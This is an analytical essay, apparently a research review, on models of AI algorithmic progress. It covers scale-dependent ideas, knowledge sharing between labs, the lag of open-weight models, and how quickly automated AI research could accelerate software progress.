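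A frontier lab whose compute stopped growing today would also be in a different position, because it would be stuck at a very *large* scale. Forethought describes research as drawing on pools of ideas, each of which becomes available when labs have enough compute for its ideas to matter. A freeze would prevent new pools from becoming available, which suggests slower progress than in the past. But the pool at today's scale may be far larger than earlier ones, and labs have had little time to explore it. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence could either raise or lower a forecast of progress at fixed compute.

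*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes measuring how much capabilities have improved at several fixed compute budgets. Equal improvements at every budget would mean that progress is scale-invariant. This test would give a better estimate of δ, but if gains were larger at large scales, it couldn't show whether small-scale ideas were scarce or researchers had little interest in them.

To separate those explanations, we need to observe a change in incentives. A lab could assign some of its best researchers to improve models at a fixed 10^22 operations for a year or two, then compare their progress with the past rate at that scale, adjusting for the extra effort. An unexpected limit on a lab's chip supply would provide a natural version of this test. If directed technical change is important, growth in A should fall when training compute stops growing, then partly recover as researchers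 change direction. If small-scale ideas are scarce, growth in A should stay low.

### Algorithms that lose value as models grow

δ can also be negative. Whitfill and Wu mention in a footnote that algorithms that are good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, and that a depreciation term could be added to the idea production equation. They don't write it out, but a simple version would be

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · R^λ − κ · g_T · A

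where κ (kappa) is the percentage of A that a lab loses when training compute grows by 1%. The lab then needs some research just to keep A where it is.

The effect on r depends on whether lost gains are easy to replace. In this equation they are, because percentage gains get easier when A falls. Depreciation therefore lowers the level of A but not its long-run growth rate, which is still r · g_R. If each discovery permanently uses up an opportunity, depreciation also lowers the growth rate, and the usual calculation underestimates r by κ · g_T/g_R. In both cases, a freeze in training compute would help algorithmic progress, at least for a time, because existing ideas would stop losing value.

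Optimisers provide some evidence of scale-dependence. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tests ten carefully tuned alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimiser. The best were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. If training compute grows with the square of model size, this implies a δ of about −0.05.

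In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, by contrast, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that three of the newer optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the researchers correctly adjusted settings such as the learning rate as the models grew. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly vanished. The settings may therefore lose value with scale while the algorithm keeps its value, although finding the right settings for each scale also takes research.

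Differences this small are hard to measure. Qiu and colleagues note that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can look like a 40% difference in compute. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) treats the question as unsettled and describes another benchmark in which different optimisers performed best.

Data filtering is a clearer case. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample produced the worst models when compute was low but the best models when there was enough compute, because large models could learn something even from poor text.

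The filters' advantage thus reversed, but frontier labs may not face this problem for a long time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, leaving the data unfiltered could become the best choice at around 10^30 operations, at least a thousand times the compute used in current training runs. The advantage of filtering might shrink well before then.

### Ideas that small experiments miss

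A lab that tests ideas only in small models would adopt the filters and could also reject ideas that help only at scale. Suppose a new method halves efficiency at 10^18 operations, but its relative efficiency grows as T^0.35. It breaks even with about seven times as much compute, and at 10^24 operations it is 63 times as efficient as the old method. A researcher who ran only one test, at 10^18 operations, would reject it.

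Running the test at several small scales would help in this case. At 10^17 operations the method would be 0.22 times as efficient as the old one, so a rise to 0.5 at 10^18 would be a strong hint that it improves with scale. But if δ were 0.05, a tenfold rise in compute would improve the method's relative efficiency by only 12%, and a 2% error in the loss would easily hide that. Over six orders of magnitude of compute, even that small δ would double the method's relative efficiency.

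Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could prevent labs from discovering efficiency gains as well as from using them. If so, large experiments are an input to discovery and not just a final check. This supports the near-frontier form of the equation, in which a larger frontier model slows research by making each experiment require more compute.

Forethought describes an effect in the other direction. As compute grows, so does the advantage of a scale-dependent idea, which makes the idea easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, where a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient, so researchers would need little skill to notice it. A lab with larger models has enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments, but it may learn more from each one. The near-frontier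 form omits this effect unless x, the factor for how informative experiments are, rises with T.

### Can developers with less compute still catch up?

Some results built on a single multiplier for algorithms still hold under scale-dependence. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier developers, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with "meek" developers on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The meek developers eventually catch up on measures with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, because both groups approach that maximum, but the gap never closes on some measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete.

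Fogelson and colleagues argue that these results still hold when algorithmic progress changes the scaling exponent, because such progress has the same effect as faster growth in the frontier developers' compute. For example, if the gap in training compute between frontier and meek developers widens threefold a year, a δ of 0.35 makes the gap in effective compute widen 4.4-fold a year. The gap still grows exponentially, and their results hold for any rate of exponential growth.

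This argument is sound for the long run, but catching up would take longer. It holds even in the min(A, T) model as long as hardware keeps getting cheaper, because a fixed budget then buys more training compute every year. If hardware stopped improving, the meek developers would be stuck at T² however good the shared algorithms became.

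## Do labs share one stock of ideas?

Fogelson and colleagues assume that every developer's algorithms improve at the same rate, so that gaps in capability come only from differences in compute. If labs keep some of their methods to themselves, each lab has its own stock of ideas, A, and a single lab's returns to research can differ from those of the whole field.

### One common stock, or one per lab

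Most estimates of r assume that labs share one stock of ideas. Besiroglu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. In their model, all researchers draw on the same knowledge, and advances made in one period are available to everyone in the next. In 2022 they could defend this by pointing out that machine learning researchers post their papers and code online and use the same software tools, and that even companies known for secrecy were fairly open about AI research. Forethought makes the same assumption implicitly when it measures effort by the number of researchers in the field.

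Whitfill and Wu go to the other extreme. In their equation lab i has its own stock, Aᵢ, which grows only through its own labour and compute:

Ȧᵢ = θ · Aᵢ^φ · Rᵢ^λ

In the paper's model, other labs' discoveries have no effect on a lab's research. This assumption doesn't affect the paper's estimate of σ, which depends only on how each lab divides its budget, but it does affect the conditions for runaway growth, because φ then covers only what a lab can build from its own past work.

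Labs share some ideas but not all of them. The threefold estimate assumes that every lab has equally good software, which Ho calls "clearly false" in an Epoch AI newsletter. But complete isolation is just as hard to believe, since rival labs all build on the transformer, which Google published. Ideas are nonrival, so labs could all use the same ones, but how many they actually share is an open question.

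### An illustration with two stocks

A simple way to combine the two models is to let a lab draw on both its own stock and a shared one, S:

Ȧᵢ = θ · Aᵢ^a · S^b · Rᵢ^λ

The exponent a measures how much the lab's own past work helps it, and b measures how much the shared stock helps. Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. These values are made up for illustration, and nobody has estimated a and b for AI labs.

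In a steady state, the growth rate of the lab's efficiency is

gᵢ = (b · g_S + λ · g_R) / (1 − a) = 0.375 · g_S + 0.625 · g_R

where g_R is the growth rate of the lab's own effort. If the lab grows in step with the field, g_S equals gᵢ, and the equation gives r = 0.5/(1 − 0.2 − 0.3) = 1. But if the shared stock stands still, the lab's own effort yields only 0.5/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.63.

The table compares the lab's steady-state progress with the prediction of an analyst who has measured an r of 1 and credits all of it to the lab's own work.

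| Lab's effort, per year | Shared stock, per year | Lab's efficiency, per year | Analyst's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| triples | triples | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| grows ninefold | triples | 6.0-fold | 9.0-fold |
| constant | triples | 1.5-fold | no growth |
| triples | constant | 2.0-fold | 3.0-fold |

In the second row, one lab speeds up alone. It improves faster than its rivals, but not as fast as its past record suggests, because growth in the shared stock of ideas doesn't speed up with it. Similarly, if one lab permanently increases its effort tenfold, its algorithms end up 4.2 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, whereas a tenfold increase across the whole field would make everyone's algorithms ten times as efficient.

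The equation probably overstates how much the leading lab benefits from S. It gives every lab the same benefit, but a lab that is far ahead already knows most of what the others could teach it.

Past growth doesn't show how much of a lab's progress came from sharing, because when all labs grow together, their growth depends only on the sum a + b. With λ at 0.5 and a measured r of 1, that sum is 0.5. The return to the lab's own effort could then be anywhere from 0.5 (if only the shared stock helps) to 1 (if only its own stock does).

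### What one lab's inputs can tell us

This affects Ho and Whitfill's estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They use OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025, when its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With a weight of two thirds on compute and the assumption that efficiency tripled every year, these figures give an r of about 0.96. The inputs come from one company, but the threefold efficiency growth is an average for the field.

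Ho and Whitfill suggest that the true r may be higher, because outside research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. This correction is right only for the field as a whole, not for OpenAI alone.

Suppose, in the two-stock example, that one lab triples its effort every year while the field's effort only doubles. The shared stock then doubles every year, and the lab's efficiency grows 2.6-fold. Dividing the growth rate of the lab's efficiency by that of its effort gives an r of 0.86, which is too low for the field (1) and too high for the lab alone (0.63). An analyst therefore needs to decide whether the estimate should predict the field's progress or the lab's before correcting it for outside research.

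### Secrecy and duplicated work

The exponent λ already allows for teams duplicating each other's work in a field where results are published, an effect Erdil and colleagues call "stepping on toes". Secrecy adds a second kind of duplication, where a lab spends months finding something that another lab already knows.

If five equal labs share everything, each benefits from the effort of all five. If they suddenly stop sharing, each benefits from only a fifth of that effort. With φ and λ both at 0.5, each lab's flow of new ideas then drops to 45% of the old level. In the long run, its algorithms are a fifth as efficient as they would have been with sharing, which is a loss of about 18 months of progress if efficiency triples each year. The long-run growth rate doesn't change.

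A gradual move towards secrecy would therefore slow progress for some years and then stop slowing it. An analyst looking at the field's total effort during those years would see more work producing smaller gains, and could easily conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

The example exaggerates the harm from secrecy in one respect, because it holds research effort fixed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that labs would have less reason to fund research if rivals could copy their discoveries without paying for experiments of their own. Labs working separately may also find different solutions to the same problem, some of them better.

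Epoch AI finds signs that followers repeat a lot of work. MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far less compute than the leaders, still spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Their shares are lower than OpenAI's, as we would expect if copying saved them some experiments. But the figures cover only three companies in different years, and some of the followers' experiments presumably tested new ideas.

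### How much do developers differ?

The most direct evidence on lab-specific algorithms comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

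Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, adjusted for guessing. Models are grouped into three release periods, and the period effect is the same for all models in a period. The developer effect is the same for all of a company's models, and the remainder is specific to each model.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. For example, the effect for the last period is 0.69 relative to the first, so a model from the last period did as well as a first-period model with 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

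| Difference | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|
| Shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers compared with small ones | 2.3-fold (DeepSeek) to about 61-fold (Microsoft and Nvidia) |
| Models from the same developer, 90th against 10th percentile | 41-fold |
| Actual training compute of the best model, first period to last | about 5,000-fold |

The 7.5-fold gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to other estimates. But all of this shared gain had occurred by the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024). The estimated gain also depends heavily on the sample. It is only 2.2-fold for the 122 models from major developers, and about 50-fold for the larger half of these models.

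"Shared" here means only that developers improved at the same time. The regression would estimate the same shared gain whether one lab published a set of discoveries or every lab secretly made the same ones in the same year, so the 7.5-fold figure doesn't measure how much labs learn from each other.

The developer effects are good evidence against a single common A, but they provide little information about the best-known labs. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers are about 9- to 13-fold, but none is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. The effects, as Mertens and colleagues describe them, include datasets, engineering skill and "teacher" models as well as algorithms. Developers use a teacher's outputs to train smaller models, which look very efficient partly because their training compute doesn't include the teacher's.

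The 41-fold spread within companies is perhaps the most surprising result. Researchers at one company can presumably use most of each other's methods, so differences this large must come mainly from something else, such as specialisation, fine-tuning or luck. A single model's score is therefore a poor guide to its developer's stock of ideas.

Compute matters most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last, which they summarise as 80–90%. The change between the two models is easier to interpret than these shares. In the units of the regression, compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3, while the remainder specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. The extra compute alone would therefore have been enough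 to produce the whole improvement of about 2.6.

Efficiency mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to that drop. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell almost 8,000-fold.

These results rest on one main benchmark, although a mathematics test gave similar results, with an 11-fold shared gain. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models from the main analysis, and including them makes frontier progress depend somewhat less on compute. Closed labs rarely publish their training compute, so the figures for 16 important models are outside estimates. Without those models, compute is still the largest contributor at the frontier, but shared progress contributes about half as much as compute instead of a quarter.

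The equation also assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, so it may attribute to compute some gains that came from scale-dependent ideas. Mertens and colleagues tested for this and found that the effect of compute rose from 0.64 to 0.80 over time, but the rise was well within the margin of error.

### How ideas reach other labs

Labs can learn from a rival that publishes nothing, because a successful release shows them what is possible and therefore where to put their effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of its design. The team's version scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used about half the compute.

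Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reviews research showing that this is a major way technical knowledge spreads between firms, and hypothesises that the same is true for AI. But researchers move between labs in both directions, and the labs with the most compute can pay the most. Epoch AI estimates that junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

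Labs, including followers, also still share ideas by publishing them. DeepSeek has published new methods that better-funded labs are free to adopt. But releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, reveals only part of how its developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data, which may account for much of the recent progress.

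Distillation, in the loose sense of training one model on another's outputs, transfers capabilities but not the methods behind them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in this way. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's output. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold.

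In the two-stock equation, distillation would appear as a jump in the follower's Aᵢ, even though the follower's researchers may not know how to build the teacher model. Distillation helps a lab catch up much more than it helps a lab take the lead, and the leaders can limit it by restricting access to their best models.

### What does the lag of open models measure?

If we could observe how long ideas take to spread between labs, we could estimate how much labs share. The nearest available measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding how much earlier a closed model first matched an open model's score.

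Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index that combines many tests.

| Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
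| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Best American open model (Amazon Ergo), December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |

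The lag may be shrinking with each new type of model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open developers took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of AI agents. They think followers identify the leader's key advances and reverse-engineer them.

All these figures depend on the test and the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later, only because time had passed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that only one closed model scored higher on a different index. The longer lags on private benchmarks suggest that some open developers tune their models to public benchmarks.

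A more basic problem is that capability depends on compute as well as ideas. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, with a threefold gain from algorithms. A follower four months behind in capability then has 2.3 times less effective compute. What this implies about its ideas depends on how many chips it used:

| Follower's training compute | Follower's algorithms | Lag in ideas |
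|---|---|---|
| same as the leader's | 2.3 times less efficient | 9 months behind |
| half the leader's | 1.1 times less efficient | 1.5 months behind |
| a tenth of the leader's | 4.4 times more efficient | 16 months ahead |

The last row is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative, and Raschka puts R1 130 days behind o1 at R1's release. DeepSeek may have needed less compute because followers gain from distillation and from knowing which approach works, and because the first version of a new kind of model is inefficient. That is more likely than DeepSeek having been more than a year ahead of OpenAI in algorithms.

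Release dates add further errors. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so the ideas in a new closed model may already be quite old. A follower may also know about an idea well before it releases its own model, because a training run can take three months.

Even a steady lag wouldn't show that labs share ideas, because isolated labs whose efforts grow at the same rate also stay a constant distance apart. A lab whose effort stops growing while the rest of the field's keeps growing would be more informative. Its algorithms should keep improving as fast as everyone else's if labs share ideas, but its progress should gradually slow if each lab has only its own ideas.

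## What happens when AI supplies the research labour and compute stays fixed?

The estimates of r come mostly from periods when people did the research and labs kept adding chips. If AI systems did the research instead, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then find still better algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop as the mechanism behind a software-driven explosion, and lists limited compute among the things that could slow it. Depletion, meaning that ideas get harder to find, also works against the loop.

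### Labour that grows with software

In Whitfill and Wu's formula, L = H + A · K/c, total research labour L is the number of human researchers, H, plus the number of AI researchers that inference compute K can run if each needs c/A units of compute. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 equally good AI researchers. If A doubles, the chips can run 2,000 AI researchers, and total labour rises by 50%. If the chips already run 100,000, doubling A almost doubles total labour. The feedback from A to research labour therefore gets stronger as AI does more of the work, and once human labour is negligible, L is proportional to A.

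The formula gives the number of researchers but not how capable they are. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models of this kind describe a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He considers them something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. If a lab used its efficiency gains to run larger, more capable researchers, c would rise along with A, and the number of researchers might not grow.

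### When does progress accelerate?

Suppose AI supplies practically all the labour, while inference, experiment and training compute stay fixed. In the growth form of the Jones equation, g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β). If A rises by 1%, so does labour. Research effort, R, then rises by s%, where s is the weight of labour at that moment. The growth rate g_A changes by λ · s − β percent, so progress accelerates if λ · s is greater than β, or equivalently if

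φ + λ · s > 1

The value of s depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu give the long-run condition for each case:

| Labour and compute | Long-run value of s | Progress accelerates if | The same condition in terms of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 1 − γ | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1 | (1 − γ)·r > 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | 0 | φ > 1 | no value of r is enough if φ is below 1 |

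If labour and compute are complements, fixed experiment compute caps R, so growth can keep accelerating indefinitely only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because it would mean even a fixed team of human researchers could produce runaway progress.

The Cobb-Douglas condition is stricter than it may look. If compute has a weight of 0.3, r must be above 1.4. If the weight is 0.5, r must be above 2, and if it is 0.7, roughly compute's share of the research budget at some labs, r must be above 3.3. An r slightly above 1 is therefore not enough unless compute hardly matters. (Davidson and Houlden's labour-only r already includes the factor 1 − γ, so its threshold is 1.)

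The other two conditions describe the long run, which may be far away. If labour and compute start with equal weights, a thousandfold rise in labour takes s to 0.97 if σ is 2, 0.26 if σ is 0.87, and 0.001 if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.87, progress could therefore still accelerate for a while if r were high enough, but r would have to be above 3.8 for progress to keep accelerating after the thousandfold rise.

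Cunningham and colleagues write the condition more generally. They add the direct effect of A on new ideas, φ, to the strength of the loop from A through AI capabilities and back to research. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. This form also covers partial automation, where people still do some of the research and the loop is weaker.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop from better AI to faster AI research is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In their calibration, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from the speed-ups that AI engineers report gives about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That figure could be well off, because engineers may misjudge how much the agents help them and faster engineering may not speed up research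 equally. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### How depletion returns after a jump in labour

Automation can achieve a lot even when it falls short of the threshold. In the lab whose algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year, λ and γ are both 0.5 and r is 1.06, which makes β about 0.47. If AI raised the lab's research labour a thousandfold overnight while its compute stopped growing, R would increase by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or about 32, and the flow of ideas by the square root of that, or about 5.6.

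The growth rate of A jumps from 1.1 to 6.2 a year. From then on, each 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate by b%, where b depends on what happens to the number of researchers. This gives

g(t) = g₀/(1 + b · g₀ · t)

where g₀ is the growth rate just after the jump and t is the time since then. The growth rate halves after 1/(b · g₀) years, by which time A has grown by a factor of 2^(1/b).

- If the number of researchers stays at its new level, b equals β, or 0.47. Growth halves in about four months, after a fourfold gain in A.
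- If the number of researchers rises in proportion to A, b is β − (1 − γ)·λ, or 0.22. Growth halves in about nine months, after a gain of about 22-fold.

The table follows both cases for three years. "Pace" is the growth rate of A relative to its rate before automation.

| Time since the jump | Pace, fixed number of researchers | Total gain in A | Pace, researchers rise with A | Total gain in A | Gain on the old trend |
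|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1 | 5.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2.3 | 7 | 3.3 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 18 | 2.4 | 49 | 3 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 58 | 1.5 | 380 | 9 |
| 3 years | 0.6 | 120 | 1.1 | 1,500 | 27 |

With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows to its old pace after about 19 months. If the number of researchers rises with A, the slowdown takes about 40 months. By then A has grown roughly 2,300-fold, compared with 40-fold on the old trend. That is seven years of algorithmic progress at the old pace, even though the lab's feedback loop was never strong enough to sustain itself.

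The old trend also depended on ever more people and chips. If the lab had stopped adding people and chips and had not automated, its growth rate would have halved in just under two years. So with fixed compute, automation still leaves the lab ahead of where it would otherwise have been, even after its pace drops below the old trend.

If r were above the threshold, growth would speed up, but slowly. With r at 2.5, β is 0.2 and b is −0.05. The growth rate then takes 19 months to double, by which time A has grown a millionfold, and in the formula A reaches infinity only after about 39 months. For r near the threshold, the size of the initial jump matters more in the first year than whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

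### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
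| Labour-only r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Rise in the pace from 1% more labour, in percent | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is λ multiplied by the weight of labour. To estimate the distance to the limits, Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take about 10,000 times as many operations as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then add guesses about how far human learning is from the best possible. They call this distance a massive remaining uncertainty.

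The simulation also makes depletion worse over time. The labour-only r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. In the median case, r starts at 1.2, so it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress slows from then on.

Davidson and Houlden report the chance that a short period will contain at least a given amount of AI progress, measured in years of progress at the recent rate. They assume that software produced half of recent progress, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. The right-hand column gives the result of a simpler calculation in which the initial speed-up stays constant throughout.

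| Progress | Period | Simulation | Constant initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, because runs that accelerate roughly balance runs that slow down. The main estimate, a roughly 60% chance of fitting three years of progress into one, therefore depends mostly on the assumed speed-up of 2 to 32 times. The loop matters much more for short bursts.

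That range comes from several rough methods. Five AI researchers guessed that such systems would speed up overall progress by between 2 and 20 times, which Davidson and Houlden convert to an average of about 10 times for software. Their own equation gives 15 times because they apply the crowding penalty, λ, only to the number of AI researchers and not to how fast they think. Applying it to both gives about 8 times.

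A serious objection to the simulation is that weaker AI systems would have made many of the easier discoveries before full automation, leaving less for the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden agree that their main version overstates the explosion for this reason. But when they ran a version in which AI assistance builds up over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. This version starts earlier, so they gave it a higher r and a more distant limit, and they think these choices probably explain the rise. The labour-only r of 1.2 may also be too high, given how quickly compute grew in the past, and a lower value would weaken the predictions of short bursts more than the one-year figures.

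### What if people still have to do some of the work?

Davidson and Houlden assume complete automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, instead assumes that AI takes over more and more research tasks but never all of them. The tasks are complements, so the ones only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest.

In this model, efficiency and capability must both improve quickly enough to outpace depletion. Efficiency is the amount of research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already taken over, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the supply of AI labour grows, but research is held up by the tasks that people must still do. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total supply of AI labour.

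If more capable AI cuts the share of tasks that need people from 10% to 5%, the most research the lab could do with unlimited AI labour rises about sixfold. This assumes Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 0.61. Tadepalli measures how quickly the human share is falling by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, a longer horizon means a smaller human share.

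Efficiency and capability improvements each have their own return to research, and both returns must be above 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. The baseline estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both are above 1 in 49% of simulated cases, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of cases. Uncertainty about how quickly efficiency is improving matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs together.

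Because the model leaves out experiment compute, its efficiency return of 1.07 is efficiency growth divided by growth in lab staff. If experiment compute had also quadrupled every year and had the same weight as labour, the return to labour alone would be about 0.4. Efficiency would then be a much tighter constraint than the 49% figure implies.

### How many researchers can work at once?

The Jones equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, and automation could multiply them very quickly. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, therefore adds a ceiling on the research effort a field can use at one time. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Software that lets teams of AI agents work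 together is one example. λ keeps its usual value below the ceiling but is in effect zero above it, so extra researchers add nothing until the tools improve.

In the worked example, suppose the lab's tools let it use only 100 times the original labour. The thousandfold rise in labour then makes progress 3.2 times as fast, instead of 5.6 times. If the tools don't improve, growth halves in about seven months, however many more AI researchers the chips can run.

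What happens in the long run depends on how quickly the tools improve:

- If they keep up with research inputs, the usual conditions for acceleration apply.
- If they improve more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

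Past data can't distinguish these cases if labs have never had enough researchers to reach the ceiling, which Trammell thinks has usually been true.

The best reply is that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and copies can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell accepts that automation could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Labs could also make their AI researchers more intelligent, or give them more varied ways of thinking so that they duplicate less work. Faster thinking shortens the steps that researchers have to do in sequence, but a month-long training run still takes a month unless labs use faster chips or run shorter experiments.

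Ord reaches a related conclusion by considering the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The Jones equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain in A immediately helps to produce the next one. But an AI system has to find an improvement, and the lab has to put it into use, before the next round can benefit. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so A can't become infinite in that period, however large the gains are.

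This rules out a literal singularity, but growth can still be very fast. Ord shows that with rounds of constant length, an equation that would otherwise give infinite A in finite time instead gives doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that when research is moving fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly progress can build on itself.

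Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for this by having the lab use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. Their results barely changed, and the chance of three years of progress in one year moved by no more than a percentage point. But their fix requires training times to keep falling as fast as progress speeds up. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum at some point, and a lab might reach that minimum well before its software reaches any fundamental limit.

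### Help from outside software research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several organisations and finds that, if they share improvements, the group can sustain acceleration even when none of them could alone. This fits the two-stock example, in which the returns to research were higher for the field than for a lab working by itself.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the rest of the economy. In its model, discoveries in one research sector make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh depletion. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

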